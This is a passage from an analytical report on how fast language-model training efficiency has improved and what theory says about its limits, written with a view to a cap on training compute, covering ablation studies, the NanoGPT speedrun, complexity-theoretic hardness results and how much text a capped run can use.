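They started with a small modern transformer and removed innovations one at a time, a procedure known as ablation. No single innovation raised efficiency by as much as fourfold. Moving the normalization step, which rescales the numbers inside the network, to an earlier position raised efficiency 1.87-fold. Replacing a simple older optimizer (the rule that turns errors into parameter changes) with a modern one raised it 1.67-fold, and the choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5 percent difference.

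The gains also overlapped. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the separate improvements since the 2017 transformer should have multiplied to a 3.5-fold gain but together produced only a 1.3-fold gain. The combined figure depends on the method of comparison, since Gundlach and colleagues get 2.7-fold from individual training runs and 1.3-fold from fitted curves.

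The full step from an LSTM to a modern transformer improved efficiency 6.3-fold. An LSTM, the leading design before 2017, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a compressed memory of it, whereas a transformer can compare each token directly with all the earlier ones in its context. The team multiplied this gain by estimates from other research: 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, 3-fold for better datasets, and 1.6-fold for tokenizers. The product is a 60-fold gain, hundreds of times smaller than the target.

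But these runs used only about 10¹⁵ FLOP. The team next trained both designs at eight widths, from 1.6 million parameters up to 11 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. The reducible loss scaled as compute to the power −0.093 for transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. The advantage was about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28-fold at 10¹⁷, and it extrapolates to 91-fold at the compute budgets of 2017. But the curves for 2017-style and modern transformers were almost parallel, so the later refinements gave about the same small gain at every size.

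The other large scale-dependent gain required no new architecture. OpenAI's 2020 scaling law advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on parameters, and the Chinchilla law of 2022 advised them to increase parameters and data about equally. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from switching, on the assumption that the Chinchilla law is correct. It gives these values:

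| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters under the 2020 rule | Tokens under the 2020 rule | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 50 million | 3.3 billion | 1.1 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.4 billion | 12 billion | 1.2 |
| 10²² | 41 billion | 40 billion | 3.4 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.2 trillion | 140 billion | 18 |

At 10²⁴ FLOP, the old rule leads to a huge model trained on very little data. A run that balanced model size and data better could match its loss with about 6 × 10²² FLOP. A team that experimented only at 10²⁰ FLOP would have seen almost no reason to change the rule.

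### 21,400-fold or 155-fold

Combining these results, Gundlach and colleagues calculated a gain of about 21,400-fold over an LSTM between 2017 and 2025, evaluating each year's methods at the compute budget typical of that year's notable models. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 846 and the rebalancing a factor of nearly 10, together 91 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, the total gain is only about 155-fold. The remaining factor of about 140 comes from applying the same methods to larger budgets.

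The difference between the 21,400-fold and 155-fold totals matters more than either number. Forethought dates both to 2017–2025, which gives doubling times of about 7 and 13 months. But Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* dates the 155-fold gain to 2012–2023, which is 1.58-fold a year, or a doubling every 18 months. One passage of the original paper gives a gain of only 20-fold at 10¹⁸ FLOP. A November 2026 revision drops the 21,400 figure and lowers the frontier total for 2012–2023 from 6,930-fold to 3,360-fold, with a range of 485 to 35,860 depending on the assumptions.

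The choice of dates has such a large effect because most of the 155-fold gain came from one invention, the transformer. Based on the experiments, Gundlach predicts a 2.85-fold gain at this scale from 2019 to 2023, after the transformer's arrival, or 1.3-fold a year.

The measured gain depends just as much on the reference method. Suppose developers discover nothing new but increase the compute used to train mixture-of-experts transformers 4.2-fold each year. Their compute-equivalent gain over LSTMs grows by 63 percent a year, because LSTMs fall further behind at each new scale, while their gain over ordinary transformers stays at 2-fold. If a cap stopped training budgets from rising, the gain over LSTMs would also stop growing.

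### What remains when compute stops growing

These results weaken the usual argument that better methods will quickly make a cap on training runs useless. If efficiency triples each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match one of 10²⁶ FLOP with the original methods after about four years. This would take about ten years at a yearly gain of 1.6-fold and nearly eighteen at 1.3-fold. Forethought concludes that a cap would work better than MIRI assumes and that the case for also restricting research is therefore weaker.

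That conclusion goes a little too far, because the slow rates come from runs about a million times smaller than the treaty's strict threshold. Methods that don't help at 10¹⁸ FLOP may help at 10²⁴, as the rebalancing did. Forethought itself describes each increase in compute as opening a new pool of possible improvements. A developer who stopped at 10²⁴ FLOP would miss the improvements that require more compute but could keep looking for those that don't, and nobody has measured how much improvement remains there.

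Gundlach and colleagues estimate that mixture-of-experts models improve efficiency by at most 2-fold at any scale. Forethought cites two other studies, one estimating a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰, with the gain rising as runs grow. These two estimates differ widely, but either would raise the fixed-budget rate at the run sizes a compute cap would allow. The totals also leave out reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues mention an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning works poorly in small models, though no one has plotted its gain against compute.

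The experiments have two weaknesses. At 40 tokens per parameter, the largest transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, so the estimate for 2023, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, extends the curves by nearly five orders of magnitude. The LSTMs may also have been poorly tuned, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but very little time on LSTMs. One LSTM's loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9 when dropout was turned off. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, was a standard setting in older LSTMs. If other settings matter as much, part of the difference between the two curves reflects a lack of tuning.

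*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), a separate study, supports the broad picture. It divides innovations into compute-dependent ones, whose main benefits appear in large runs, and compute-independent ones, which help at every size. Its estimate for the transformer uses translation results from 2017. The smaller transformer needed 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to match an earlier model that had needed 7.7 × 10¹⁹, and the larger one needed 2.3 × 10¹⁹ to match one that had needed 1.2 × 10²¹. The study estimates a gain of 20- to 50-fold, somewhat below the 91-fold extrapolation but far above the 6-fold gain seen in tiny runs.

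They also trained small GPT-style models at two sizes. The compute-independent innovations together gave an efficiency gain of up to 3.5-fold. With the compute-dependent ones, the smaller model did worse than the baseline and the larger model only matched it. This result fits the theory but doesn't demonstrate a gain. Some of their other estimates are looser. For example, they credit DeepSeek-V3 with an 11-fold advantage over Llama 3.1-405B by comparing chip-hours, although the two models were trained on different data and different chips.

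Sanderson and colleagues conclude that limits on hardware would not stop progress, while Forethought concludes that progress at fixed compute would be slow. Both can be right, because the field did make a real 3.5-fold gain but took years to do it.

### Better data or better models

The ablations trained every model on the same dataset, because losses on different texts are not comparable. They therefore do not measure what developers gained by choosing better text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared test scores instead. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public training recipe and a public dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. The earliest dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The makers of the latest dataset filtered scrapes of the whole web with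 a classifier trained to recognize text that improves models.

They trained models on combinations of recipes and data collections, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data raised efficiency 12.0-fold, and six years of better models raised it 3.7-fold. Data and models contributed almost independently, since adding their separate effects explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. If the gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over the six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

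The 3.7-fold gain from models, about 1.24-fold a year, is close to the 1.3-fold a year from Gundlach's experiments, even though the first comes from test scores and the second from loss. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a higher guess for the core learning algorithm, with perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018 on top of the gain from the transformer. Its author disclaims expertise and relies largely on Gundlach's paper, so this guess adds little independent support.

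The 12.0-fold gain from data is harder to interpret. A filter that favours text resembling exam material will raise exam scores more than it improves the model in general. Gundlach has the same worry about FineWeb-Edu, a filtered dataset that Andrej Karpathy used to match the small GPT-2's score on a sentence-completion test with less than a tenth of the tokens the original is estimated to have used. Some of that saving may also come from less repetition, since OpenAI trained GPT-2 on many passes through a small dataset. Gundlach suspects that better text alone, at a fixed dataset size, accounts for only a 2- to 4-fold gain. Repetition probably doesn't explain Patel and Han's result, though. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens, which even their oldest collection could supply without repeats.

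Patel and Han doubt that their split holds for large models. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one may learn more from a bigger, messier collection than from many passes over a clean one. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which reports that filtering helps at small budgets but eventually hurts at large ones. If so, the gain from filtering would be smaller at 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers could still gain by finding more text or generating it with other models, but Patel and Han did not test these methods.

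They also argue that the 3.7-fold figure understates the value of research on models, much of which made larger runs possible by keeping them stable and within the chips' memory. This kind of research is worth much less under a cap, because developers already know how to carry out the largest run the rules allow.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

An average rate over several years can't show whether gains shrink as people use up the available ideas. For that we need a task that many people have worked on for a long time, and the NanoGPT speedrun is the best public example. Entrants train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed stream of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips, in as little time as possible (Jordan, 2024, *Modded-NanoGPT*). Karpathy's reproduction of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 set the starting mark of 45 minutes in May 2024. In June 2026, Wang (2026) reported that the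 group Recursive SI had cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.34, which is about 35 times faster than the starting mark.

| Period | Record at start | Record at end | Time to halve at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 min | 2.99 min | 2 months |
| January to July 2025 | about 3 min | about 3 min | no clear progress |
| The next three months | about 2.9 min | 2.33 min | 9 months |
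| Autumn 2025 to March 2026 | 2.33 min | 1.43 min | 7 months |
| March to June 2026 | 1.43 min | 1.29 min | about 18 months |

Progress has slowed a great deal since 2024, but not smoothly. As with OpenAI's loss curve, the six-month stall in early 2025 was poor evidence of a limit. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes the improvements that ended the stall, many of them not published anywhere else. A commenter on the LessWrong copy wrote that they had believed the contest was saturated after its first 15-fold gain.

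The early gains were large mostly because contestants were catching up. The baseline was a 2019 model, so they began with five years of other people's research to apply. METR (2026) classified the 77 records set by March 2026, which together gave a 31-fold speedup. Ideas that contestants imported directly from papers or software libraries contributed 6.7-fold, ideas they adapted 3.0-fold, and ideas they invented 1.6-fold. Only one of the first 20 records relied on an idea contestants had invented, the Muon optimizer, compared with a third of the later records.

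A 31-fold gain over 22 months is about 6.5-fold a year. Gundlach instead spreads the gain over the seven years from GPT-2 to 2026, when researchers developed the underlying ideas, and gets 1.6-fold a year. That is the better estimate of how fast the field improves a small model at fixed data. The 6.5-fold rate measures how fast an outdated recipe can improve once people apply known ideas.

By May 2026, improvements were hard to find. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students tried about two dozen changes, most of which made things worse. The one that worked removes from each attention layer's output some of the information that the token already carried. It added 36 adjustable numbers, let them cut 30 of 1,440 training steps and saved about 0.6 seconds. They found that replacing a component rarely helped because others had spent months tuning the existing one,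 whereas an added component had no tuned predecessor to beat.

The optimizer branch of the contest, which counts training steps instead of seconds, shows something similar. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 AI models without internet access made 153 attempts, some lasting more than a week, to improve on a baseline of 3,290 steps. The best model, Claude Fable 5, cut this to 2,726 steps, compared with a human record of 2,600. None of the models found a fundamentally new method. The human record is only a 1.27-fold improvement over the baseline, which already used Muon.

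The speedrun only partly shows what diminishing returns under a compute cap would look like, because it fixes the loss and lets the compute fall. The original run took about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and Gundlach attributes nearly all of the speedup to using fewer FLOP, with only a 1.1-fold gain from faster software. Contestants therefore work with ever smaller runs, in which methods that need longer to show a benefit can't compete. djdumpling gives this as the reason several new optimizers failed, since they need more than 1,500 steps to warm up. Developers under a cap would keep their full budget and could still use such methods. The rules also forbid changes to the training text and the tokenizer, although an unofficial run with a better tokenizer beat the record at the time.

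Some gains from the speedrun carry over to larger models. Two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, have since used Muon. Jordan scaled the October 2024 recipe up to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 on one test at 2.5 times lower cost than Karpathy's version. The recipe was about 3.5 times faster than the baseline at the original size, so a large part of the gain remained after a twelvefold increase in parameters. Jordan expects some of the other tricks to fail at scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network.

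### Falling prices are a different measure

The price of training has fallen much faster than the compute it requires. In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduces, Karpathy estimates that GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and that a slightly better model now costs about $73, a 600-fold reduction. But Gundlach estimates that the price of a FLOP fell about tenfold between 2019 and 2024, which leaves roughly 60-fold, or 1.8-fold a year, to be explained by better data, better methods and software that uses chips more fully.

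The price of running a finished model is an even less direct measure of training efficiency. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) documents how quickly the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen. Cheaper chips, smaller profit margins and better serving software can all lower that price without any change in training. Developers can also lower it by using more compute to train a smaller model. Under Hoffmann's version of the Chinchilla law, a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens can match the loss of the earlier example, which has 80 billion parameters and trains on 2 trillion tokens. The smaller model costs about an eighth as much to run, but training it takes 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than twice the original budget and over the treaty's strict threshold.

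## Checking what theory proves about the least data and computation learning needs

Measured gains show how much training efficiency has improved, but only a mathematical proof could rule out further improvement. Some of the limits people cite are proven theorems, others hold only if an unproved conjecture is true, and many are just curves fitted to existing models. To judge a claimed limit, a reader needs to know which of these it is, which learning methods it covers and whether it applies to ordinary text.

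### Why no-free-lunch theorems don't limit language models

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems of 1996 show that no learning method beats guessing when averaged over all possible problems, which seems to rule out general progress in learning methods. For example, if all strings of 20 bits are equally likely, the last bit is as likely to be 0 as 1 whatever the first 19 are, so every rule for predicting it is right half the time.

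The no free lunch theorems are correct, but almost all the strings they average over have no pattern. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. There are few short programs, so fewer than one string in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string. English is much more compressible, since Shannon estimated that it carries 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter, compared with 4.75 bits for random letters and spaces. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real learning problems share a great deal of structure and that neural networks are well suited to it. The theorems show that an efficient learner must favour some patterns over others, but they don't limit how efficiently it can learn from text.

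### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that favours simple patterns in the most general way possible. It combines the predictions of every possible program and gives a program of k bits a weight of 2⁻ᵏ. If a program of k bits computes the true probabilities of the text, the predictor gives any text at least 2⁻ᵏ times its true probability. In logarithms the factor becomes a sum:

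predictor's total loss ≤ total loss of a perfect predictor + k bits

The excess is at most k bits, however long the text is. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that the result's only assumption about the text is that its source is computable.

Nobody knows k for human writing, since the program would have to contain the grammar of every language and the facts people write about. If k were 10 billion bits (1.25 gigabytes), the excess over 2 trillion tokens would average at most 0.0035 nats per token. The earlier example model, which trains on that many tokens, finishes with a reducible loss of 0.14 to 0.23 nats. If k were a trillion bits, the bound would be 0.35 nats, which is higher than the model's reducible loss.

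The least data a learner needs also depends on k. A learner with no prior knowledge has to identify one of up to 2ᵏ equally likely sources, and a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits. Learning a source of 10 billion bits therefore takes at least 600 million tokens. The example model uses about 3,000 times as many, so if the source is that simple, proofs about data do not rule out large gains in sample efficiency.

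No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor. To weigh every program, it would have to determine which ones eventually produce output, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can do this. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) describes the predictor as computable only in the limit, and Leonid Levin's search method as the best way to approach it. Levin's method tries programs in parallel and gives the shorter ones more time, so the computation it needs roughly doubles with each extra bit of program length. With 10²⁴ FLOP, and only one operation per program, a search could cover programs of up to about 78 bits, or roughly ten characters of code.

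A close approximation may not keep the guarantee either. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that a predictor can match the ideal one almost perfectly on average and still have a total squared error that grows exponentially with the complexity of the source. The proof makes the predictions worse only after opening sequences to which the ideal predictor assigns very low probability, so the average barely changes. But a particular source may produce those openings every time. This is a worst-case result and doesn't show that trained language models fail this way.

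### Theories of the scaling exponent

Solomonoff's bound leaves out how much computation learning takes. Theories of the scaling exponent are attempts to explain why the loss of real networks falls as slowly as it does.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, model a network as mapping each input to a point on a d-dimensional surface. The network divides the surface into cells and makes a linear prediction within each. Halving the width of the cells requires 2ᵈ times as many cells and parameters. The error of a linear approximation to a smooth function shrinks with the square of the cell width, and the loss scales as the square of that error, so it shrinks with the fourth power of the width. Loss should therefore fall as N^(−4/d), where N is the number of parameters.

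The formula fitted well on artificial data with a known number of dimensions. For GPT-type language models, the measured exponent of 0.076 implied about 53 dimensions, but a direct measurement gave at least 90. Hoffmann's later exponent of 0.34 for parameters would imply only 12 dimensions.

The poor fit matters less than the fact that the result is an upper bound on loss. It guarantees that a suitable learner does at least this well, but a better learner could do better still. A limit on efficiency would need a lower bound on loss. Sharma and Kaplan therefore state that the exponent is at least about 4/d. It can be larger if, for example, the data split into independent parts, because a network can learn each part separately and only the part with the most dimensions sets the exponent. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) prove similar upper bounds for larger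 datasets and larger models, and then conjecture that the bounds are also good estimates.

A more recent theory comes closer to a limit for text, because it predicts the exponent from the text itself. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, reason that a model can use a token n places back only if the training data reveal a correlation at that distance. The correlation weakens as n^(−β), while the sampling noise in P training tokens shrinks as P^(−1/2), so the usable context grows as P^(1/(2β)). The uncertainty about the next token that a longer context could still remove falls as n^(−γ). Putting these together gives

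reducible loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent | Reducible loss removed by ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 | 28% |
| Short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 | 35% |

Small models that the team trained from scratch improved at about these rates, although the formula was not fitted to them. But the usable context in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, whereas large models train on trillions of tokens and can process more than 100,000 at once. The Chinchilla fits also have larger data exponents, 0.28 and 0.37, on a different mixture of text.

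Cagnetta and colleagues allow that a better learner could beat the formula. In artificial languages with a simple hierarchy, convolutional networks, an older design for images, learn from less data than the theory requires because they apply what they learn in one position to all the others. The team suggests that a broad class of deep networks shares one exponent and differs only in the multiplier, in which case a better architecture would bring the same gain at every budget. Gundlach's experiments are evidence against this, since transformers had a steeper exponent than LSTMs, though poor tuning may explain some of the difference.

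Developers can also change the data. According to *Effective Frontiers* (2026), the exponent depends on how much of a dataset consists of rare patterns, so a curated dataset should give a steeper curve. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) shows that discarding the right examples could in theory make error fall exponentially instead of as a power of dataset size, and reports faster-than-power-law improvement on three image datasets. The gain depends on knowing which examples to discard. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that score examples individually stop working when they keep 30 percent of the data or less.

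Other derivations rely on assumptions that themselves need explaining. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives a scaling law from word frequencies, but has to assume that the entropy of text also follows a power law. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that fitted constants change with the range of model sizes in the fit, so a good match between theory and measurement may not hold for larger runs.

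*Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) proves two lower bounds on loss, which are the kind of bound a ceiling on efficiency requires. One applies to every method that learns from a given number of samples, and the other to every gradient-based method with a given number of FLOP. Both hold only within the paper's simplified model of training. In the compute-starved stage of that model, the loss decays exponentially in compute divided by the seventh power of the number of samples. For a million samples that divisor is 10⁴², so unless the constants are enormous, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would barely reduce the loss. Real runs of that size reduce it a great deal, so we can learn little about them from this bound.

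### Problems with plenty of data and no fast method

A learner may have enough data to determine an answer but no practical way to find it. The standard illustration is learning a parity. Someone secretly picks a subset of 1,000 switches. Each example shows a random setting of all the switches and whether the number switched on within the subset is odd or even, which gives a linear equation about the subset. With slightly more than 1,000 examples, the elimination method taught in school algebra finds the subset in about a billion steps.

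If one label in ten is wrong, about 1,900 examples still contain enough information to identify the subset, but elimination fails because it adds equations together and the errors accumulate. A sum of 10 equations is right 55 percent of the time, and a sum of 50 is right 50.0007 percent of the time. The solver could try to draw 1,000 examples without an error, but the chance of that is about 1 in 6 × 10⁴⁵. Better algorithms exist, but *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) reports that even with far fewer errors, the best known ones are much slower than polynomial time (time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size). Most experts believe no polynomial-time algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

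Statistical-query lower bounds do have proofs, because they apply only to a restricted kind of learner. In the model that Michael Kearns introduced in 1993, a learner can request the average of some quantity over the data but can't see individual examples, and the answer may be off by a small tolerance. Any two parities are uncorrelated, so the learner gets very little information from an average about which one is correct. With a tolerance of 0.001, it can rule out at most a million candidates per query. There are 1.3 × 10³⁰ parities on 100 switches, so checking them all takes about 10²⁴ queries.

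These bounds interest AI researchers because gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, also works from averages over batches of examples. But the bounds apply only to methods restricted to averages. Elimination uses individual equations, and it solves the same error-free puzzle with 100 switches in about a million steps. Gradient descent can also escape the bound in principle if the batches are very small and the arithmetic is precise enough. A statistical-query bound therefore limits a family of methods, and a developer can look for a method outside that family.

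Some text resembles a noisy parity. A long stream of encrypted data, for example, looks random without the key, but a short program containing the key could generate it. Solomonoff's predictor would eventually learn to predict the stream, but a learner with 10²⁴ FLOP would not if the encryption is sound. The lowest loss a learner with limited compute can reach may therefore be higher than the entropy of the text. Encrypted passages are too rare to affect average loss much, but nobody knows whether more ordinary text contains structure that is equally hard to extract.

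### Which hardness results survived October 2026

Conditional results depend on their assumptions, and one of the most popular, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for n true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each, needs time of at least 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. In October, OpenAI proved that time 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) is enough, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a second refutation, with an algorithm that uses no randomness.

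Some results on learning lost their support as a consequence. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size*, by Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues, had shown that learning certain formulas built from AND and OR takes more than polynomial time, assuming the randomized version of the hypothesis, which covers algorithms that flip coins. Anthropic's algorithm refutes that version too, since an algorithm may ignore its coins. The formulas could still be hard to learn, but the paper's argument is no longer evidence that they are.

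The results in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) hold up better. The paper constructs learning problems that a learner with unlimited time could solve from a handful of examples, but for which any fast learner needs as many examples as the designers choose. This is close to what someone setting a compute cap wants to know, because it shows data substituting for computation. The 2025 paper assumes that NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, requires exponential time. Fortnow points out that the new algorithm covers 3-SAT and its close relatives but gives nothing new for many other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman, so the assumption still stands if it concerns NP as a whole. Another of the paper's results needs only the much weaker assumption that fast randomized algorithms cannot solve every problem in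 NP.

Results based on cryptography also still hold, for now. *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions* (Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets, 2026) relies on a strong form of program scrambling and on a conjecture about the length of logical proofs. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) uses the hardness of noisy parity to show that another learning problem is hard. Learning with errors, a close relative of noisy parity that uses larger numbers than 0 and 1, underlies new encryption standards. In November Anthropic announced a faster quantum algorithm for related lattice problems, but *AI破解加密传言反转，但OpenAI模型仅用五小时完成高难度网攻测试* (南, 2026) reports that a 21-member review group found the algorithm far from breaking those standards. OpenAI and Anthropic stated on December 5 that the weaknesses they had since disclosed in other cryptography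 do not affect the standards either.

A refuted conjecture can still leave practice almost unchanged. Two others were refuted at about the same time, as Bill Gasarch recounts in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). One held that finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero takes about n² steps, and Anthropic found a method that takes n^1.9992. For a billion numbers, that saves 1.6 percent if constant factors are equal. Similarly, for 3-SAT with a million variables, the new exponent is about 0.97n before accounting for its hidden constant. The refutations do weaken confidence in the other conjectures, which experts had also believed because many people had tried and failed to find a faster method.

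### The cost of each step

A developer might also keep the learning method and make its arithmetic more efficient. Whether this helps under a compute cap depends on what counts toward the cap.

| Change | FLOP performed | Time and energy |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | Unchanged | Up to about half |
| More parameters, with the same number used per token | Unchanged | Somewhat higher, because of memory and communication |
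| Skipping zeros scattered through a matrix | Lower | Often unchanged on ordinary chips |
| Three rounds of Strassen's method | About a third lower | A smaller saving, because of extra data movement |

Lower precision helps a developer who is short of chips or electricity, but it doesn't free any FLOP for further training. The rules also have to specify how to count operations. An inspector who uses the estimate 6 × N × D would miss the savings from skipping zeros or using Strassen's method, while one who counts the operations performed would include both.

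Matrix multiplication makes up most of the work in training. The schoolbook method multiplies two n-by-n matrices with n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 blocks with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it recursively lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. By 2024 other researchers had reduced the exponent to about 2.371, and most expected it to reach 2 eventually.

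OpenAI proved in October 2026 that matrix multiplication can achieve an exponent of 9/4 and in November that no lower exponent is possible, as Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The theory of training efficiency lacks a comparable result, a lower bound that applies to every method and that known methods can approach. OpenAI's manuscript also gives a lower bound of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for n × n matrices of each size, though the computer-checked proof covers only the exponent. For matrices 10,000 wide, typical of a large model, the schoolbook method uses 10¹² multiplications and the bound is 5 × 10⁸, so faster exact multiplication could never reduce the number by more than a factor of 2,000.

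The practical saving is far smaller. OpenAI's first proof gave no explicit algorithm and, according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), no matrix size at which the method would be competitive. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) has since supplied an explicit algorithm, but Maier expects no change to practical computing. Improvements at small sizes are modest. For 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers, the method found by Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for Strassen's method applied twice, according to a post archived by the Lean community (2025). The 9/4 bound also does not limit learning itself, because a network may not need exact products of arbitrary matrices. A developer could design one that uses approximate products, or matrices with a pattern that reduces the computation needed to multiply them.

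Storage may limit what a small model can know. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter in 2024, and John Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter in 2025. At those rates, a model with 80 billion parameters holds 20 to 36 gigabytes, or 3 to 5 percent of the information in its 2 trillion training tokens. These figures describe current networks. The only strict limit is the size of the parameters themselves, which is 160 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Mixture-of-experts models can also store facts in parameters that most tokens never use, which adds no FLOPs for those tokens.

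### The missing bound for language

A theorem that set the ceiling on training efficiency would have to cover every learning method, apply to ordinary text and give a figure for a particular compute budget. No result so far does all three.

| Claimed limit | Basis | Methods covered | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed to learn a source of k bits | Proof | All | Yes, but k is unknown |
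| Queries needed to learn a parity | Proof | Only those that work from averages | No |
| Hardness of noisy parity | Conjecture | All | Perhaps encrypted passages |
| Exponent of 9/4 for matrix multiplication | Proof | All exact methods for this one step | Only if the model needs exact products |
| Exponent of γ/(2β) for data | Theory with small-scale tests | Networks like today's | Yes |
| 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter | Measurement | Networks like today's | Yes |

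The main obstacle is that mathematicians can rarely prove that a task needs much computation. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two outside mathematicians noticed a new lower bound in OpenAI's work on matrices after it was published. To check whether n items are all different, a circuit of simple logic gates needs a number of gates that grows slightly faster than n. Every earlier bound for problems of this kind had grown only in proportion to n.

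For learning, a lower bound proportional to n is little more than the computation needed to read the data. At one operation per token, reading 2 trillion tokens takes 2 × 10¹² FLOP, while the example run uses 9.6 × 10²³. No theorem rules out reaching the same loss with compute anywhere between these two figures, which differ by nearly twelve orders of magnitude.

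## Working out when data and reward signals become the limit

Forecasts that AI companies will run out of text assume that training runs keep growing, which a cap on training compute would prevent. A developer under such a cap is unlikely to run out of ordinary text, but it could run short of excellent text and of training problems whose answers someone can check.

### How much text a capped run can use

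The number of tokens depends on the budget and on how the developer divides it. Let r be the number of training tokens per parameter, so that N = D/r. Substituting this into training compute ≈ 6 × N × D gives

D ≈ √(r × C / 6)

With r = 20 tokens per parameter and C = 10²⁴ FLOP, D is about 1.8 trillion tokens. Raising r a hundredfold raises D only tenfold, because the model becomes ten times smaller. Developers often choose a high ratio because a smaller model costs less to run. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 had nearly a hundred times the compute-optimal ratio, according to the 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022). *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) uses a ratio of 600, following DeepSeek V4.

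The last two columns of the table compare each run with an estimated 300 trillion tokens of usable public text and with DCLM-Baseline, a strictly filtered web dataset of 3.8 trillion tokens.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Training tokens | Share of 300 trillion | Passes over DCLM-Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 20 | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 0.6% | 0.5 |
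| 10²⁴ | 600 | 17 billion | 10 trillion | 3% | 2.6 |
| 10²⁴ | 2,000 | 9 billion | 18 trillion | 6% | 4.8 |
| 10²⁶ | 20 | 910 billion | 18 trillion | 6% | 4.8 |
| 10²⁶ | 600 | 170 billion | 100 trillion | 33% | 26 |
| 10²⁶ | 2,000 | 91 billion | 183 trillion | 61% | 48 |

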